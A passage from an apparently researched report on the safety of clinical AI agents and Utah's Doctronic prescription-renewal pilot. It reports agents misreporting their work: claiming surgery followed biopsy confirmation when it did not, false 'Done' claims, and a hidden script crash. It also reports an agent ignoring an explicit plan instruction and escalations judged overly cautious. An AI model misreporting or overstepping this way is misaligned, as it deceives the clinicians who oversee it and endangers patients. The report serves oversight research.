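The labels on the 39 unfinished runs are more useful for deciding what to fix. A run could have several labels: agents got stuck or repeated themselves in 30 runs, ended with an unmet prerequisite in 22, failed to adapt to new evidence in 16, and acted too early in 15. *RealICU* (2026), a benchmark based on intensive care records, likewise found that agents held on to early interpretations and ignored later evidence. The agents also tended to recognize part of a syndrome and propose the full treatment before ruling out reasons not to give it.

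In one WARD run, GPT-5.6 Terra performed simulated cancer surgery before the biopsy result was available. It read the result afterward, then stated that the surgery had followed biopsy confirmation. A doctor who read only that statement would think the steps had been done in the right order, and would need the log to find the mistake.

### False reports of success

An agent falsely reports success when it says a task is done but the system's state shows otherwise. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those, or 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often inferred that an action must have worked instead of checking.

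In a separate set of personal-app tasks, when agents failed and gave an explicit status, they reported success 76% of the time. This figure is a poor estimate for current agents because those agents ran on older models and Advani included only designs that sometimes admitted failure.

LLM judges were bad at catching false reports. Advani tried five judges with several prompts, and none had an AUROC (0.5 is guessing) above 0.65 on the customer-service runs. Giving them the full task specification didn't help. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached an AUROC of about 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false reports and the best judge found 13%. But half the classifier's flags were false alarms. It also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline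 tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so a hospital would need labeled examples from its own agent.

Where possible, it is safer to check the system itself than to rely on the agent's report. False reports made up nearly half the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system's state. Advani treats the customer's ability to check as a hypothesis for the difference, because only one domain allowed it. The result is another reason to have software look for the potassium order in the record when an agent reports completion. More than half the severe errors at the Charité arose at that point.

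The check has to be specific, because an agent may do real work in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after uploading its code to the wrong repository. A clinical check that looks for any new potassium order could similarly accept an order in the wrong patient's chart.

Requiring agents to report their progress more often does not replace checking the state of a run directly. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), software stopped a run if the agent left out a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, while premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. The paper recommends using progress reports for diagnosis, but not as the sole authority when software can determine the state directly.

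### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

An agent's report can match its log exactly and still be wrong if the computation is wrong. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing Claude Sonnet 4.6's analyses of data on 7,802 eyes treated for a common cause of vision loss with a published analysis. The study covered three ways of using Claude (Chat, Code and Cowork) and 18 runs that included a statistical analysis.

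When the agent wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs analyzed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 because they used a strict inequality, like reading "65 or older" as "older than 65". The code produced no error message, and the main survival estimates barely changed. Repeating the analysis would not have revealed the mistake, because all six runs agreed. In a stroke-risk calculator, the same mistake would give every 65-year-old one point too few.

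When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, the number of eyes was correct in seven of the eight runs that finished. But the agent made another error by including the number of injections in the statistical model, even though the researchers had written in the plan to leave it out and explained why. Wu and colleagues recommend checking the formula in the code, since a correct plan doesn't guarantee correct code.

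In one run, a root error led to a false medical claim. The agent switched from the programming language R to Python and divided the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This inflated a measure of the model's accuracy from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty analysis looked better than the correct one. It also reversed the direction of a result, and the agent then wrote that patients with better initial vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time. Because the error was in the analysis, editing that sentence would not have fixed it.

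In another run, the agent's script crashed. The agent fixed the problem, reran the analysis and reported the new results without mentioning the crash, so anyone who checked the original script would have been reading the wrong code.

Eight of the 17 written summaries were fully satisfactory, and two contained clinically meaningful errors. The study used one agent and one cleaned dataset, so these proportions may not apply elsewhere. The published analysis was also an imperfect standard because some of its variables violated an assumption of the statistical method. The agent reproduced this weakness, although it could usually run the relevant checks when the researchers asked.

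### What hazard analysis adds

Trajectory analysis can explain only failures that appear in a log. Engineers and hospitals also use hazard analysis to try to identify failures before they happen. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), as *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines it, starts with the ways each component could fail and predicts the effects. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the actions that control a system. Analysts consider whether harm could follow if an action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early (*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, 2025).

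These questions apply readily to potassium treatment:

| Problem with the action | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The agent's note mentions an order that it never placed. |
| Incorrect | The order has twice the right dose. |
| Mistimed | The order takes effect after another doctor has already treated the patient. |
| Out of sequence | The agent orders potassium before it reads the kidney result. |
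| Prolonged | A daily order continues after the potassium level is normal. |
| Stopped too early | The agent closes the task after one dose, although the level is still low. |

A benchmark that ends when the agent places the order would not record the prolonged treatment. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA also covers harm that arises when every part works as designed. For example, an agent might leave the kidney check to the doctor who signs the order, while the doctor assumes that the agent has done it. Nobody would then have checked the kidneys, even though the log would contain no wrong step.

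Searches of PubMed and preprints found no published FMEA or STPA of a clinical agent built on a language model. The mammography study applied STPA to a healthcare robot. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used language models to suggest ways a radiotherapy planning workflow could fail, but the models were not the subject of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a non-clinical tool based on a language model. It identified hazards such as a model call that the system never logs and a report released with unresolved validation errors. An unlogged call also matters for trajectory analysis, because the root error might be in the missing step.

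Hazard analysis takes a lot of expert time, and a list of possible failures doesn't show how often each one happens. A hospital could turn the list into sandbox tests. For example, it could add a new kidney result just before the agent places its order, then use the logs to count how often the agent misses the result.

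## Supervised use with patients and the step to more autonomy

Sandbox tests leave out much of what happens with real patients, who forget which drugs they take, abandon a questionnaire halfway or fall ill weeks after an order. Supervised use can capture some of this. The company Doctronic, which has used AI to renew prescriptions in Utah since January 2026, is the clearest example of a developer planning to remove the supervision afterward.

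Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah admitted Doctronic to a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials can waive laws for companies with promising technology. This sandbox involves real patients and drugs, unlike a simulated health record.

### From a photo of the bottle to the pharmacy

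The process and the rules for reviewing it appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
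3. The system queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
4. A chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The system applies clinical guidelines to the answers. It then sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

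The system may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it may renew has 192 entries, from vitamins to anticoagulants such as apixaban. Pharmacists can see when a renewal came from an AI system and can refer the renewal to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a human reviewer at any point.

Physicians' review becomes lighter in three phases.

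| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterward |

The largest change comes after the first 250 patients, when physicians review renewals after the system issues them instead of confirming them first. A physician can still correct a renewal, but the patient may already have taken the drug. On Liu and Liu's scale, this moves the system from human-confirmed execution (A2) to bounded delegated action (A3).

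Published accounts differ on two details. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each class of drugs, not the first 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. Both differences greatly affect how much the reviews can reveal.

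### How much of the system is an agent

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* describes "over 100 specialized AI agents" that work together, and the agreement also calls the product a multi-agent system. But the designers set the order of the main steps, the list of drugs and the possible outcomes in advance. Generative AI conducts each conversation, and a language model judges it for quality assurance.

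The agreement does not specify whether ordinary code or a language model makes the renewal decision. It mentions both "predetermined safety thresholds" and an AI system trained on medical protocols. The published workflow includes nothing like a planner that writes new sub-plans for each patient. The system is therefore closer to a fixed workflow that uses language models than to the hierarchical agents in earlier sections, although individual components may run as agents.

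This design is probably sensible for a repetitive task, but it means that good results in Utah would be weak evidence for an agent that chooses its own steps on a hospital ward. Doctronic's main write action is to repeat a prescription that a clinician once considered appropriate, whereas a ward agent might have to choose a new drug and dose.

### The company's figures and the state's

Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. The agreement figure comes from the first five months of the pilot, when Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the decisions. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. The 97% is the share of cases in which at least one of the two considered the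 renewal appropriate.

In the other 28% of cases, the AI passed the decision to a physician. Physicians agreed with this 69% of the time and called the rest overly cautious. For every 100 decisions, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 4 |
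| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated the case, physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated the case, physician found it overly cautious | 9 |

Counting either physician's approval can only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician checked the 66 cases that the first had approved. If the second physicians would also have agreed with 91% of all the recommendations, both physicians would have agreed on only 85% (91% + 91% − 97%). Under that assumption, the agreement rate is 85% if a renewal needs both physicians' approval, 91% if it needs the first physician's, and 97% if either's is enough.

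When the pilot began, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) quoted a state spokesperson citing an even higher figure from company data, in which the AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. This is presumably the result in Doctronic's proposal, where treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, though the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term drugs, so the result is little evidence of whether the AI can renew them safely.

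About three months into the pilot, the state published a status report on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

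Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. These later figures come from data that Doctronic reported to the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. KUER, a public radio station, published them on October 22. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state. Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns, and in each of these, two physicians disagreed with the AI.

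The AI completed fewer than 600 requests, under 26% of the total, but in the early data it recommended renewal for 72%. The 72% presumably counts only requests that reached a decision. A physician may still have been involved in requests "completed by the AI", since the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began.

We can't calculate an exact error rate from the 13 flagged renewals without knowing how many the clinicians reviewed. They would be 0.6% of all 2,317 requests, or 2.2% of 600 renewals. A flag also doesn't establish that the renewal harmed anyone. But these cases deserve more attention than the agreement rate, because two physicians judged, independently of the AI's recommendation, that something was wrong.

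### What 250 clean reviews can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. By the formula used for MIRA's prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. If they review another 1,000 and again find none, the upper limit falls to 0.24%, or about 24 in 10,000. If they review only 10% of that second group, again finding none, they will have reviewed 350 renewals in all, and the limit is 0.85%.

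These calculations assume that the reviewers recognize every serious error. If they catch only a share $c$, the limit becomes

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{c} \approx \frac{3}{cn}$$

where $n$ is the number of reviewed renewals. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught about a third of the flawed drafts. Renewals may be easier or harder to check, so the table uses that rate only as an illustration.

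| Reviews with no serious error found | Reviewers catch all errors | Reviewers catch 70% | Reviewers catch a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.34% | 0.72% |

A single serious error also changes the result. One in 250 reviews would raise the first figure in the table from 1.2% to 1.9%.

Whether the 250 reviews cover all drugs or one class matters even more. The formulary has nine classes, so reviewing 250 decisions in each would require at least 2,250 reviews, almost as many as all the requests in the first nine months. If the 250 reviews instead cover the whole formulary, some classes will have very few. Finding no errors in 20 reviewed renewals of anticoagulants and related drugs would still be consistent with an error rate of 14% for that class, and hundreds of correct renewals of allergy tablets would do little to lower that figure.

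Patients may also change over time, since early users could be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than later ones. Doctronic may change the system too. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the AI to approve more requests after physicians found some escalations overly cautious. The AI would then approve some cases that it previously passed to a physician. Its earlier approvals are weak evidence about how it would handle those cases, because they include none of that kind.

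In the third phase, physicians could easily miss rare errors. If a month's renewals include ten serious errors, a random 5% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them, and a 10% sample has a 35% chance. Random checks can still detect a large decline in quality, but the state would need other ways to find rare, severe errors. Checking every anticoagulant renewal and a small sample of vitamin renewals, for example, would make better use of physicians' time than sampling both at the same rate.

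### Why agreement with physicians is not the same as safety

A physician can agree with the AI because both lack the same information. For example, the 68-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation now takes apixaban and asks for a renewal. Her kidney function has worsened, but she doesn't know this and says she feels well. The AI recommends renewal, and a physician who reads the same conversation agrees. The case counts toward the agreement rate even though the dose may no longer be safe.

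The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recognizes this gap in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably include recent blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a doctor's note about stopping a drug. The office concludes that these records matter most in long-term disease management, which is the kind of care Doctronic provides. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't see.

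Some of the reviewing physicians seem to have noticed the same problem. TechTarget reports that for the 9% of recommendations the first physician didn't approve, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that renewal was appropriate. When a second physician then approved the renewal without those results, the agreement rate rose without any new information about the patient.

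The agreement rate also gives every case the same weight. An AI that agrees with physicians on 97% of renewals could make only harmless mistakes in the other 3%, or it could miss internal bleeding in a few patients. In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, the state reports that physicians agree with the AI about as often as with each other. This doesn't show that the AI makes the same kinds of mistakes as physicians. Physicians may disagree about different patients, while software can repeat one mistake for every patient with the same condition.

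The absence of reported adverse events is also weak evidence of safety, because Doctronic may not learn of every harm. The agreement requires it to report harm it becomes aware of, but a patient with a bleed might go to an emergency department where staff have never heard of Doctronic and may not connect the bleed to the renewal. Following patients for several months and checking hospital, pharmacy and death records would give a much better count of harms. It would also reveal benefits, such as fewer missed doses.

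Even that count would need to be compared with the harm that occurs without Doctronic, since some patients have strokes or bleeds after physicians renew their drugs, and others become ill because they run out. The office cites an estimate that not taking drugs as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. If Doctronic prevented enough missed doses, it could make patients safer overall despite some bad renewals. The pilot cannot show whether it does from physicians' agreement alone.

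### Physicians' objections and the state's response

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed its April letter calling on the state to suspend the program. The chair, family physician Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' medical histories have often changed when he sees them after six months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He singled out blood thinners, which become more dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer or another source of internal bleeding.

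The American College of Physicians objects to letting AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time, arguing that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening disease or a complication. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also rejects the idea that renewals are administrative work that software can safely automate. Physicians have a professional interest in keeping control of prescribing, but the state's own memo contains much the same argument about missing clinical information.

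Utah officials defend the pilot by comparing it with ordinary care. Busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and many telehealth doctors never see a patient's full record. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The officials argue that requiring Doctronic to see a complete record would hold it to a higher standard than some existing services.

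This is a reasonable argument against expecting perfection, but the comparisons are inexact. The office itself notes that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. An AI that repeatedly renews a prescription over months may also have more chances to miss a gradual change than a pharmacist who provides one emergency supply.

The office considered requiring access to the patient's EHR or a free telehealth visit, but recommended encouraging patients to choose one and recording their reasons if they refused. Compulsory access would exclude some people who need the service most, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also relied on the formulary to limit risk, stating that it excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But according to Nonalgorithmic, the formulary includes levothyroxine for thyroid disease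 and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, both of which need blood tests for safe use.

The same memo proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. It would also require blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can lower potassium. These changes address specific ways a renewal can go wrong, so they are probably more useful than a general instruction to escalate complicated cases.

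Who is responsible after an error is also disputed. In its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it could not be liable for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals in the pilot from the cap. The state agreement preserves injured patients' legal remedies, but a patient might still struggle to establish whether the company, a reviewing physician or someone else was responsible.

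When Utah's pilot launched, there were no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state's later slides report that such an evaluation has started. They also list other changes to the pilot, including clearer liability terms, better access to records and the removal of one drug. The state has also set up a joint working group with the medical board.

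### First prescriptions for acne

Utah went further in October 2026, when it authorized the first state-regulated path for an AI system to issue initial prescriptions, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). The path covers only acne, and a doctor must review every case.

An initial prescription is harder than a renewal because no clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The system has to distinguish acne from other skin conditions, choose a treatment and check for reasons not to use it, such as pregnancy. But if a doctor approves the treatment for each patient, the system's authority can remain at A2. A system that renews allergy tablets without individual approval has more authority (A3), even though its task is simpler.

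The doctor would need adequate photographs, the patient's history and enough time to consider other diagnoses for this review to be meaningful. If the AI has already labeled a rash as acne, automation bias could make the doctor less likely to question that diagnosis. A hospital considering a similar system should therefore test reviewers on cases with a wrong diagnosis as well as cases with a wrong dose.

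Utah is also expanding its experiments beyond Doctronic. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's effort. Legion's pilot covers renewals of psychiatric drugs. Utah officials have asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals, each of which would need its own evidence.

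### Rules for granting and withdrawing authority

Utah's agreement moves Doctronic to lighter review after a set number of patients. The agreement's benchmarks include the AI's approval rate, its agreement with physicians and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but the list sets no minimum score for any of them. A high approval rate could mean either that the AI is efficient or that it approves too much. The state can stop a poor system because it can end the agreement at any time, but it would be better to define poor performance beforehand.

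Liu and Liu propose two documents that could make this decision clearer, an automation scope of practice and an autonomy safety case. Together, the documents would set out the agent's permissions, the evidence for them, the operating conditions and the remaining risks. If those conditions no longer held, the agent's operators would withhold an action, reduce the agent's authority or suspend the agent.

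The Utah memo's proposed safeguards for apixaban could form part of such a scope of practice. The first three rows below follow those proposals, and the others are constructed examples.

| Question | Possible entry for apixaban |
|---|---|
| What may the system do? | Renew the existing prescription, starting with a 30-day supply. |
| When must it stop and call a physician? | The patient reports bleeding, a new interacting drug or a recent or planned procedure. |
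| What else must happen? | Current laboratory values are on file, and a physician sees the patient at about day 90 and reviews the treatment twice a year. |
| What evidence supports this authority? | Physicians have reviewed enough apixaban renewals and followed the patients for bleeding and stroke. |
| What risk remains? | A patient may forget to mention a new painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding. |
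| When does the authority end? | The laboratory connection fails, a reviewer finds a serious error or the company changes the model. |

If the laboratory connection fails, the system could return to A2 and prepare renewals for a physician to approve, rather than stop entirely. But someone would have to check that this fallback works, because a physician who receives hundreds of unexpected renewals in one day may not review them carefully.

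Under the evidence principle in the American Medical Association's October 2026 framework, Utah would have to ask whether the first 250 reviews support unsupervised renewals of each kind of drug, not just whether Doctronic has completed them. Neither this principle nor Liu and Liu's proposal sets a maximum error rate. Choosing one is partly a value judgment, because stricter limits could prevent some harmful renewals but leave more patients without timely treatment.

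Utah officials are considering several longer-term approaches. One would place AI under a collaborating physician. Another would treat it somewhat like a new doctor, with training evaluated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a state-monitored "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. Others rely on clinical trials or monitoring throughout a system's use. A sensible policy could combine these, because a trial before release wouldn't detect a fault that a later software update introduced.

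### The FDA's position

In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene in the Utah pilot. Utah's agreement still makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permissions it needs.

A decision not to intervene is not clearance based on a review of safety and effectiveness, so it gives a hospital no evidence that the AI works. It also doesn't settle how the FDA would treat an agent that chooses drugs, adjusts doses or acts on inpatients. Developers may still see the decision as a sign that they can test similar systems in states that offer legal waivers. Doctronic has already spoken with regulators in Arizona.

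### The missing trials in hospitals

A search found no published results from prospective trials of tool-using agents that act in hospitals. Google's AMIE study involved real patients and live supervision, but AMIE gave advice and placed no orders. Duke researchers plan a trial of ClinGuard, but it would not test unsupervised action. Kim (2026) reports in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that clinicians in Nairobi have used an AI tool to check their notes. A study there has examined whether patients benefited, but because the tool checks clinicians' work, the study tests advice rather than delegated action.

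Trials need many patients to detect rare harms. Suppose 0.5% of patients have a serious drug-related event after ordinary renewals, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 1% when an AI system handles renewals. With the usual 5% significance threshold, they would need about 4,700 patients in each group, or 9,400 in total. That is four times the number of requests Doctronic received in nine months. Smaller trials could still measure missed doses, waiting times and the errors that physicians find before a renewal reaches the pharmacy, but they could easily miss a doubling of serious harm.
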